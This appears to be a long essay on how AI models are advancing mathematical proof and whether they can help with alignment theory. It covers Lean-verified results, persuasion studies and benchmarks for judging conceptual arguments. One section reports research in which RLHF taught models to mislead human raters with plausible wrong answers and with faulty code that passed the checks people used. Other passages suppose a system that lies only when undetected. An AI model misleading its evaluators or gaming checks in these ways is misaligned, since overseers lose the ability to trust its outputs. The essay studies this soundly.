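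For First Proof, in February 2026, a group of leading mathematicians published ten questions that had come up in their own work and kept the answers encrypted for a short time, so that no model could have learned them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that the problems require complete arguments in specialised fields, which are hard to check without experts. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems and concluded that five of its proofs were probably correct. It had initially included the proof for problem 2 as a sixth, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis. Most of the experts who assessed Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia judged that it had solved six problems, but they disagreed about one of the six.

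The two companies' scores can't be compared fairly, because their methods differed and OpenAI's staff chose the best of several attempts on some problems. The error on problem 2 is more informative, because people with every reason to check the proof carefully still believed it was correct.

FrontierMath asks for answers that a program can check, so it does not need expert graders. The research institute Epoch AI published its hardest set, Tier 4, in July 2025. It had 50 research-level problems, and the best model at the time solved about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch made the corrections after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so even questions written by specialists need checking. The high score does not show that Astra can prove its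 answers, because no one graded the reasoning.

Epoch's FrontierMath Erdős set contains 68 open problems posed by or associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Astra, which answered nearly every Tier 4 question, solved two of them (about 3%) in a run with a fixed budget. People have already tried and failed to solve the Erdős problems, whereas whoever writes a Tier 4 question must know the answer. A fixed-budget run also shows how often a model fails, which companies usually don't report when they announce successes.

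### The Navier–Stokes claim

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The model's proof constructs a vortex that shrinks and speeds up until this happens, while its energy stays finite.

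OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the procedure. The staff gave separate groups of agents different official versions of the problem. Versions A and B ask for a proof that solutions stay smooth, and versions C and D ask for a proof that they can break down. The staff also set some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve one about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used a coding tool to collect the most useful findings from each group and pass them on. Eighty-eight hours after the first agents started, a group of about 10,000 agents found a proof of version C. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and verify the Lean version of the proof.

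By this account, people contributed no step of the argument, but they chose where to concentrate the effort and arranged for the groups to share findings. The result therefore falls between assisted and autonomous work.

The Lean proof gave mathematicians good reason to take OpenAI's paper seriously. Bastounis and colleagues then compared the paper with the Lean code and found differences. One lemma in the paper bounds a function and its first m derivatives using the first m + 4 derivatives of another function. The Lean code sums a different series, so its closest result needs the first m + 5 derivatives and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a substantially different argument.

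OpenAI has confirmed the mismatch, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*, but it probably does not threaten the theorem. The Lean proof passes the check, so the weaker bounds must be enough for it, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen believes the Lean code solves the problem. But the written proof, which people will learn from, is still less certain than the formal one. Bastounis and colleagues prove that faithful translation of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result covers every possible ambiguity, so it implies little about how often translations go wrong in practice. Their examples are better evidence of that, though they give no error rate.

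Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* explains a different objection, which many experts share. Version C allows an external force to act on the fluid, and the model's proof uses a very contrived one. Most researchers wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up without an external force. Shortly after OpenAI's announcement, three mathematicians posted a proof that the model's method can never work in that case. The mathematician Luis Silvestre told Howlett that the model's proof answers the Clay Institute's question but leaves "the most important problem" open. The model did nothing wrong by proving Version C, which is one of the options in the official statement that a mathematician wrote in 2000, but most experts cared about a different option.

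Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the Clay Institute has called the problem "apparently" solved. The institute's rules require a long review.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. They form 372 families, each of which may contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, the model produced results for about 9% of the problems. Most results came from one fixed procedure. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

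About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, or roughly 156 if each family has one main result, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). For the other 58%, readers must rely on the written argument. Within a day of publication, OpenAI had withdrawn the three manuscripts affected by the sign error and revised another 14. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* lists problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations among the reasons for the revisions. These 17 are 2.4% of the manuscripts. The true error rate is probably higher, because one day is only enough time to find the most obvious mistakes.

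Since then, experts have examined only a small part of the collection. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a leading user of Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported more reactions. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had sent them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was kinder about the ones he read, which he thought cited other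 people's work better.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. Without them, it is hard to know whether the model solved 9% of a representative set or selected questions that suited it. Several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the questions itself, because those questions are so specific or go against expert opinion.

One of the largest claims is a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem. In late November, 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a *Financial Times* report, described the proof as still unchecked. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that the result had simplified his research, but that he did not know whether anyone understood the proof. If the proof is wrong, any work he bases on it may be wrong too.

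Another major claim concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The manuscript gives a new region of the plane that contains none of them. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that the mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that it would have been "an instant Fields Medal" if a human had done it. A much stronger result superseded it six weeks later.

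### Proofs that nobody has read

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the zeros of interest lie on a single line. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof that he had found with Claude, in the form of 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, declared their full confidence in it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks:

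1. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
3. Two independent tools compared the theorem he had proved with Mathlib's statement and found them identical.
4. Several independent programs checked the proof itself, including Lean's official kernel.

Sutherland's own check confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis for one wider family of functions. On 22 November, the Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved, because its rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance.

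The third check guards against the kind of slip that Polu and Bailey found. It works because people only need to read the statement, which is short, and machines can check the 17 million lines of proof. Since the Riemann hypothesis rules out zeros everywhere to the right of the line, the result also settles whether OpenAI's region without zeros is correct, but not whether the argument in OpenAI's manuscript is sound.

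By the standard used here, this is an assisted result. Alpöge worked with Claude for months and credits it with a specific step in the argument, choosing the length of a chain of constructions called theta lifts. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he admits to limited mastery of some of the mathematics. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end. A person can therefore guide a model to a correct proof that they don't fully understand.

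A result about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces, shows the same gap between certainty and understanding. In October, OpenAI said that a model had proved the theory mathematically consistent. Proving this is half of another Millennium Prize Problem. A committee of five physicists checked that the Lean statement matched the problem and accepted the result on 10 November. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee published about a million lines of Lean but not the 1,147-page written proof, which its members "do not claim to fully understand".

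OpenAI announced two more results on the same day in October. One extends the Kakeya conjecture, about the space a thin needle needs to turn, to any number of dimensions. The other disproves the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. OpenAI released the model's output for both so that experts could start working out what the results mean.

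In early December, researchers outside OpenAI, including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, noticed that one of the company's proofs also contained the solution to a harder problem, about how large the circuits for certain computations must be. Nobody had asked the model to prove this result. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, which relays a report in *New Scientist*, stresses that people had to recognise why it mattered.

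### What this gives alignment theory

None of these theorems is about alignment, but they make it plausible that models can prove alignment theorems too. Much of the theory of debate belongs to complexity theory, where models have now produced major results, and proofs about alignment are no harder to check than other proofs.

The best-documented case close to alignment is in learning theory, the mathematics of how well a system can generalise from data. In *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (2025), Sellke and Yin ask whether a standard way of fitting a statistical model can get worse on average with more data, as some learning methods do. Earlier researchers had specifically identified data from a bell curve as an unsolved case.

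Suppose the bell curve has a mean of zero and an unknown variance, which we estimate by averaging the squares of n observations. For n greater than 2, the expected extra loss compared with knowing the true variance is

½ [2/(n − 2) + ψ(n/2) − ln(n/2)],

where ψ is the digamma function, a smooth function closely related to the logarithm. The loss is about 0.82 for three observations, 0.36 for four and 0.07 for ten. To prove that it always falls, write m for n/2 and differentiate the bracket with respect to m. The slope is −1/(m − 1)² + ψ′(m) − 1/m. A standard inequality gives ψ′(m) < 1/m + 1/m², so the slope is less than 1/m² − 1/(m − 1)², which is negative for every m above 1.

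In this simplest case the proof takes a few lines. Sellke and Yin's paper also covers bell curves in several dimensions and another common family of distributions. They report that versions of GPT-5.2 Pro derived all the results. People supplied no proof strategy or intermediate steps, but they asked the model for further results, checked its proofs and wrote them out. The work is new, correct and close to autonomous. Its value to alignment is less clear. Developers would like to know that more safety training cannot make a model less safe, but a theorem about bell curves doesn't establish that for neural networks.

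Debate theory and agent foundations, the study of idealised agents, have no equally well-known example. This may reflect publicity more than ability. Companies spend heavily on prize problems and announce the results, while a lemma that a model contributes to a paper about debate may get one line in the acknowledgements. The theory of debate also shows why a powerful prover might not speed up the field much.

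The original debate theorem assumes that an honest debater can always find the flaw in a false argument. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described experiments in which this failed. A dishonest debater could build an argument so large that neither side knew where the mistake was, even though the honest side was sure there was one. The theorem was still correct, but real debaters lack the abilities it assumes. Having a model prove the theorem in Lean would not have revealed this.

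Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras responded in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) by changing the definitions so that the honest debater needs only limited computing power. Their theorem also requires that small changes in human judgements have only a small effect on the outcome. Google DeepMind has published a Lean formalisation of one of these theorems, so a model could try to improve the theorem's bounds and have the proof checked automatically. Whether human judgements about a real AI system meet the new condition is still a fuzzy question.

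The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of explaining neural networks, has tried to turn an equally vague idea into a conjecture. The idea is that if something extremely unlikely turns out to be true of a mathematical object, there should be a reason for it. Eric Neyman's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) states a version for reversible circuits, which turn each string of 3n bits into another without losing information. A circuit counts as special here if no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. In a random circuit, each of the 2²ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros has about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of giving an output that does too. On average about 2ⁿ of them do, and the chance that none does is roughly e^(−2ⁿ). For n = 10 that is e^(−1024), too small to expect by chance.

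The conjecture is that every special circuit has a short explanation that a fast program can verify, and that the program accepts no explanation for 99% of random circuits. ARC hopes that explanations of this kind could one day account for a neural network's behaviour, including the absence of rare failures. A model could try to prove or disprove the conjecture today, but ARC would still have to interpret the result. It would have to decide whether neural networks resemble these circuits closely enough for a proof to help or, if the model found a counterexample, whether the idea was wrong or only this version of it.

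Checking Alpöge's result took only a day, partly because number theorists had agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis says long before anyone proved it. Mathlib has no vetted definition of an honest answer or of a system that accepts correction, and alignment theorists do not agree on how to define either. If a company told a model to prove its system safe, the model could satisfy the request by proving a weak statement, much as version C let a model solve a different problem from the one most experts meant.

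Models may still help improve definitions by finding counterexamples to bad ones. GPT-5 refuted one of Feldman and Karbasi's conjectures while trying to solve the problem behind it. Similarly, a theorist who proposes a definition of honesty could ask a model to find a dishonest system that satisfies it. Each counterexample would show her something the definition must exclude. She could check many of them herself in minutes, because verifying that a system satisfies a formal condition is usually easier than thinking of the system. If the model found none, she still would not know whether the definition captured what she meant by honesty.

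## Sustaining an argument when there is no answer key

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, use the term "conceptual question" for questions such as whether a definition of honesty captures what people mean by the word. Nobody has access to the right answers to these questions and no accepted method settles them, but people can make progress by weighing arguments. Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, writes that AI systems will also face philosophical questions that people can't answer for them.

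### Where a fluent argument slips

In a sound conceptual argument, the author uses each term in the same sense and keeps to the same premises throughout. The author also answers serious objections instead of just mentioning them, and claims no more than the premises support. A text can fail in all these ways even if none of its sentences is obviously false.

Suppose a company asks a model whether the successor to its current AI system will be honest. The model replies that the current system told no lies in 10,000 test conversations, so it is honest, and that the successor will be honest too because the company will train it in the same way. The model adds that the tests were varied and realistic, in response to critics who worry that a system may behave differently when it recognises a test. Finally, it argues that the successor will be more capable, so it will understand even better why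 honesty matters.

The word "honest" changes meaning early in the argument, from nobody having caught the system lying in tests to the system having a general disposition not to deceive. A system that lies only when it can't be caught would pass the tests without having that disposition. The argument also can't rely on the successor being both similarly trained and much more capable, because the company has probably trained a much more capable system differently. The reply to the critics fails because tests that look realistic to people may still look artificial to the system.

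The conclusion is also too strong. If the system lied in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of seeing no lies in 10,000 would be (1 − p)^10,000, which is about 5% when p is 0.03%. The tests therefore rule out only rates above roughly 0.03%, at the usual 95% confidence. At a million conversations a day, a rate of 0.03% would still mean 300 lies a day. This limit also applies only to the current system, in conversations like those tested.

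More tests of the same kind would not help much with the main worry. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first. An honest system and a system that lies only when it is safe would both pass the tests, so someone who thought honesty four times as likely before should still think it four times as likely afterwards. A defensible conclusion is that the current system rarely tells lies that testers can detect, and that this is some reason to expect the same of a successor with similar training.

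Researchers have begun to test models for slips like these. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) proposes a measure of whether a model applies a concept consistently. The model uses the concept in one answer, and further prompts test whether it applies the concept the same way when evaluating that answer. A model could still score perfectly by using the wrong concept every time.

A harness can also make the structure of an argument explicit. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a prototype that Clay is developing with Caleb Ontiveros, which so far covers philosophical questions about AI research. It coordinates AI tasks that investigate sources, develop arguments and examine objections. For each argument, it records the premises and a separate claim about how they support the conclusion, which can have its own objections. In the honesty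 example, this claim would be that a system which tells no detected lies in tests probably never deceives anyone, and writing it out makes it much easier to attack. Pensatura also uses Lean to check formalised arguments.

### Demski's account from 2024

In his 2024 post *LLMs for Alignment Research*, Abram Demski compared how useful models were for programming and for his own work in alignment theory. When a model wrote bad code, he could keep pointing out the problems until the code worked, which was sometimes faster than writing it himself. But of his attempts to discuss technical safety work, he wrote, "I just get garbage." His comparison draws mostly on versions of Claude before Claude 3, and he found GPT-4 worse for his purposes.

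The contrast puzzled him because a programmer who turns a description in ordinary language into a formal specification is doing something similar to a theorist who turns an informal idea about agents into axioms. He thought an important reason might be that models had seen much less mathematical philosophy than code, but he wasn't sure. He also accepted that mathematical philosophy might be harder, but thought this would explain only part of the difference.

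Demski's most specific complaint was that Claude and GPT-4 enthusiastically accepted whatever he said and summarised his points back to him, without adding insights or useful criticism. When Claude did reason in a more structured way, it was usually wrong, and he called its reasoning "based more on vibes than logic". It also kept proposing Constitutional AI, the method Anthropic had used to train it, as the solution to whatever alignment problem they were discussing. He thought Claude understood that Constitutional AI was an idea about alignment, even when its arguments for why it was relevant made no sense.

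Demski said these were impressions, and he had no systematic experiments. He noted that models help beginners more than experts, so he might only have discovered that he was a better safety researcher than programmer. Claude 3, which had just come out, seemed somewhat better to him.

Commenters raised two objections. One accepted the complaint for conceptual work but pointed out that many people in AI safety do a lot of fairly normal machine learning and mathematics. This objection is stronger now that Claude Code writes almost all of the research code for Leike's team at Anthropic. But that doesn't help a theorist like Demski, who needs a colleague to find the weak point in an idea.

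The other objection was about prompting. Demski said he typically wrote many pages about a topic, occasionally pressed enter, skimmed the reply and carried on. Sometimes he asked for an outline or a mathematical version, but he found the results mostly boring and bad. A commenter who had never succeeded with a long conversation recommended asking one question, rephrasing it and generating several answers.

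Demski proposed pairing safety researchers with engineers who would build tools for them. The researchers would mark specific faults in a model's text, see how the model would change in response, and correct the change if it had unwanted effects. He also suggested connecting models to proof assistants so that the models could formalise parts of an argument. He opposed making an automated alignment researcher the goal, because he wanted people to stay involved and wanted an approach to alignment that didn't itself consist of using AI.

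### Losing the thread in a conversation

A year later, a large experiment gave the commenter's advice some support. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 instructions, for tasks such as writing code and solving school mathematics problems, into pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per message. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. A model that answers before it learns about the melting will say three hours, and then has to abandon that answer.

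All 15 models did worse when the information arrived in pieces, by 39% on average. When the researchers listed the same pieces in a single message, the models kept about 95% of their original performance, so the wording of the pieces was not the main problem. Scores on good runs (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points on a 100-point scale. The same model with the same information might succeed once and fail badly the next time.

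Laban and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 93% on four of the study's tasks when it had the whole instruction at once and 59% when it got the instruction piece by piece. Repeating all the earlier pieces in every message raised this to 65%, and one complete summary at the end raised it to 77%. Models proposed full answers too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, relied too heavily on their earlier attempts, and neglected the middle of the conversation. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest, perhaps because their longer replies contained more assumptions.

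*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the losses come from a gap between what users intend and what models take them to intend, rather than from missing ability. It reports that a method designed to close this gap significantly reduced the losses across a range of models.

None of these tasks is a conceptual argument, and the models in the 2025 study are now old. But in Demski's sessions, too, the idea emerged over many pages and the model replied before he had finished explaining it. A wrong answer about snowballs is easy to spot at the end, but a theorist who revises her idea halfway through a conversation may not notice that the model is still defending the earlier version. She can lower the risk by writing out the revised idea in full and starting a new conversation.

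### Persuasive and correct answers

Training can make weak arguments harder to recognise. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score a model's outputs. If the raters miss an error, training does not reward the model for avoiding it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether a model would then learn to produce outputs that look correct but aren't.

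In one experiment, a small model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and wrote an argument for its choice. People had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other experiment, a model wrote a program, and students had ten minutes to test it. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure how often people accepted wrong ones. They trained the models with ordinary reward signals and never told them to deceive anyone.

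People approved the models' outputs more often after training, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the task and the reward, but correctness barely changed. In one version of the reading task, approval of wrong answers rose from 41% to 65%. The model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to write consistent arguments with subtle causal fallacies. In the programming task, the model learned to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tended to use.

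The change makes approval much less informative. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct and readers approve 90% of the correct ones. If they also approve 41% of the wrong ones, an approved answer has a 69% chance of being correct. If they approve 65% of the wrong ones, the chance falls to 58%.

These models had about seven billion parameters, and their judges had little time, so the figures don't describe current models or careful experts. The more lasting difficulty is that Wen and colleagues discovered the problem using an answer key, which conceptual questions don't have.

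Much stronger models have since shown that persuasion can depend little on accuracy. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), members of the public discussed UK policies by text with an AI system or a person, and rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues and had paid time to prepare. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a neutral conversation, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

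The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a system to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods, since their sense that the other side had lied or made things up barely correlated with the share of claims that were inaccurate.

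Among people contacted again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Alignment researchers who read an argument slowly may also be harder to mislead than members of the public in a 14-minute chat. Even so, a long model-written argument may seem convincing mainly because it contains so many claims.

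Competitive debate has the same problem, because debaters must be able to argue for either side. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier et al., 2025) reports that expert coaches preferred its system's cases to those of human debaters. If a system can argue strongly both for and against a policy, the audience can't tell from the strength of a case which conclusion is right.

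There is some evidence in the other direction. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports this result for subjective questions and concludes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. That would help human judges catch a model that argues against its own beliefs, but not one that is sincerely mistaken, which is more likely in a confused area of theory.

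### How well models judge arguments

Cooper and colleagues built a dataset that tests models on arguments instead of conclusions. People who disagree about utilitarianism, for example, may agree that an objection about infinite populations is irrelevant to a version of the theory that covers only finite ones. The dataset pairs short position texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety with critiques of them. Researchers scored each critique from 0 to 1 for qualities such as strength, clarity and how central its target was, and gave it an overall score. The models had to predict these scores.

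One position text contains an argument that is meant to derive a moral duty from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". Three researchers gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because saying that someone believes in a duty doesn't assert the duty. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and praised it for finding a hidden "ought". The better critique is that the second premise is the moral one, since it implies that Bertie must do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes he ought to do. The researchers scored that critique between 0.95 and 1.

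The graders agreed with one another more closely than GPT-5, the best model at the time, agreed with them. Emery Cooper rated nearly every critique in the first version. On a combined measure of disagreement, where 0 means identical scores, three other researchers differed from her by 0.14 to 0.16, and GPT-5 differed from her by 0.20 to 0.21.

In a separate trial, four researchers independently rated 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They then discussed the results in meetings for seven to eight hours. Individual raters differed from the final average by 0.08 to 0.13 before the discussion and by 0.06 to 0.07 afterwards. GPT-5 differed by 0.17. Three large disagreements remained, including one over how intuitive a particular example was. The raters agreed on the strength of one critique even though they disagreed about whether its conclusion was true. They agreed more closely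 than the TASTE researchers did on proposals, but the tasks differ, and the raters here had a detailed rubric and mostly worked together.

Newer models are better at this task. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines a larger version of the dataset, called LMCA, with two other tests. LMCA has 1,461 critiques and makes up 60% of the index. As Epoch AI explains, the LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Expert ratings are noisy, so even an ideal judge would probably score only about 85.

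The second test, ACCoRD, makes up 20% and checks whether a model's stated beliefs are consistent with each other. For example, a model should never give "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. The remaining 20% comes from DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions that involve predictions of one's own behaviour or copies of oneself. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of them correctly. Random guessing gets 40%, according to Epoch AI.

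The best overall score in August 2026 was 73.6, by Claude Opus 5, against an estimated ceiling of 91. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect LMCA to start reaching its ceiling in about a year. They developed the index at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, together with Anthropic, whose model scored highest. A high score would also mean that a model agrees with a small group of researchers, which nearly always includes the same person and may have blind spots.

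### Writing arguments

The index doesn't yet measure how well models write arguments. Models wrote about half the critiques in the first version of the dataset, and these were disproportionately weak. Some made a correct point and then continued in a way that showed no understanding of it, so the raters couldn't decide how much credit to give. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the team deliberately included model-written critiques that were hard for models to judge.

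Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, summarises a study by Yibo Meng and three colleagues, who followed 16 philosophers for three years and had them assess anonymised answers to philosophical questions. The philosophers increasingly acknowledged the formal competence of generative AI, but they became stricter about what they regarded as genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have learned not to mistake fluent prose for philosophical thinking, or they may have raised the standard whenever models met it. Asking them to write down their criteria before they saw any answers would help to distinguish these explanations.

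Editors and forum readers see much more unfiltered work. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, says that philosophy journals now receive significant numbers of AI-generated papers of dubious quality, although he expects AI systems to drive a significant part of philosophical research in future. On LessWrong, a forum where many alignment theorists publish, readers have argued about people who believe a model has helped them make a scientific breakthrough. One sceptical view is that models are productive only when the task is very easy, when precision doesn't matter, or when the user could have done the work alone. A milder view is that most of these breakthroughs aren't real, but nobody can dismiss all of them in advance. Either way, readers have lost an easy way to filter work, because a well-organised essay no longer shows that its author spent much time thinking about the subject.

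### Ability, training or prompting

A model may argue badly because it lacks the ability, because its training rewarded something else, or because the user prompted it badly. The last is the easiest to test. A researcher can give the same model all the material in one message, with a few examples of good and bad critiques and no sign of which view she prefers. In Laban and colleagues' experiments, a single complete message recovered most of the lost performance. Cooper and colleagues found that examples made models reason more thoroughly about critiques and avoid some mistakes, but not all. Poor prompting probably explains part of Demski's experience, but not Claude's error about Aunt Dahlia.

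The evidence for a weak training signal is less direct. In the 2025 tests, letting models reason before judging a critique made little difference, and sometimes made their judgement worse. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train this reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, and that it doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. Ryan Greenblatt reports that models barely try on conceptual tasks that are hard to check, which also fits this explanation.

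A better test would train a model on expert ratings of arguments in one subject, such as ethics, and then measure the quality of its arguments about AI safety. If a little training greatly improved its arguments about AI safety, the model probably had most of the ability already. If only its ethics arguments improved, it may just have learned what those raters liked. The experts who grade the final test should have far more time than the raters who supplied the training data, or the experiment could repeat the failure that Wen and colleagues found.

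We can't use the rising index scores to separate ability from training, because each new model usually differs from the last in both. A more informative test would have one model write a hundred critiques of the same position and another model choose the best. If the chosen critiques were excellent, the first model would have the ability but use it unreliably. Experts would still have to grade the chosen critiques without knowing who wrote them, because a model that makes the Aunt Dahlia mistake when judging would probably choose critiques that make it too.

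## New ideas, and how they differ from inspiration

In early 2025, the agent foundations researcher Cole Wyeth wrote that language models had never done anything important. He said they had proved no theorem anyone cared about, written nothing people would want to read even a year later, and made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science". Demski suspected this was too strong and asked LessWrong readers for counterexamples.

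### The examples from 2025

Demski's own example was a second-hand rumour about a chemist who couldn't get one step of a synthesis to work. After searching the internet for a solution, the chemist asked a model, which explained what was probably going wrong and suggested a different set-up that worked. The chemist assumed that the model had copied the idea, but couldn't find it online even when he knew what to look for. If the story is true, it is an assisted result, because the model supplied an essential part of the solution and laboratory work confirmed it. But people are more likely to pass on a story like this than one about a model's useless advice.

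Another reader mentioned the immunologist Derya Unutmaz, who had reported that OpenAI's o1-pro came up with a new idea for immunotherapy. Others replied that Unutmaz was a known enthusiast who tested models for OpenAI, and that nobody had shown that the idea worked. His prompt had also told the model to draw inspiration from other fields, including Battle Royale video games, so the suggestion to look for an unusual connection came from him.

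The most discussed case was Google's AI co-scientist, a system that generates scientific hypotheses. A team that included the microbiologist José Penadés gave it a question whose answer they had found but not yet published. It returned five hypotheses. One matched the team's answer, and another was new to them and seemed worth investigating. Readers objected that the team had chosen a problem they knew had a satisfying solution, and had given the system a related finding of their own that may have hinted at the answer. It was also fairly likely that at least one of five guesses would sound right.

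How much the match means depends on the chance that a single guess would be right, which nobody knows even roughly. If the clues had narrowed the possibilities enough to give each of five independent guesses a 20% chance, at least one would match 67% of the time. If each guess had a 1% chance, at least one would match only 5% of the time.

Two examples came from mathematics, where results are easier to check. Google DeepMind's FunSearch had a model write millions of programs, kept the most successful and prompted it for variations on them. A few of the programs built a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. A cap set is a collection of points from a grid with three positions in each direction, no three of which lie on a line. A sceptic replied that the model had only generated programs inside a larger system, and that the system had not gone on to prove other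 theorems.

The other example was a paper by Ghrist, Gould and Lopez, in which models proposed an interesting conjecture. The mathematicians proved the result first, and the models then found a proof that the mathematicians considered clearer and more elegant. The models also wrote many wrong proofs, and the mathematicians picked out the good one. The result may not have been new.

One reader used this paper to argue that a model and a person can have an insight jointly. A mathematician working alone might think of five half-formed generalisations and reject four. The fifth fails too, but she notices a useful trick while testing it. If a model produces the candidates and a person rejects or completes them, they are sharing work that one person normally does alone, so it seems wrong to give the person all the credit. Giving people all the credit until models can manage the whole process would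 also make the models' eventual success look like a sudden jump. The argument works well for the conjecture in Ghrist's paper, because the model stated it. It is weaker when a model's output only reminds someone of something, since a random word can do that too.

Wyeth said in the same discussion that a proof of any open conjecture would count, as long as nobody had constructed the conjecture for the purpose. The results of late 2026, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, meet that standard, so his claim about theorems no longer holds. Neither does his claim of "precisely zero" insights, because Alpöge credits Claude with a specific step in that proof.

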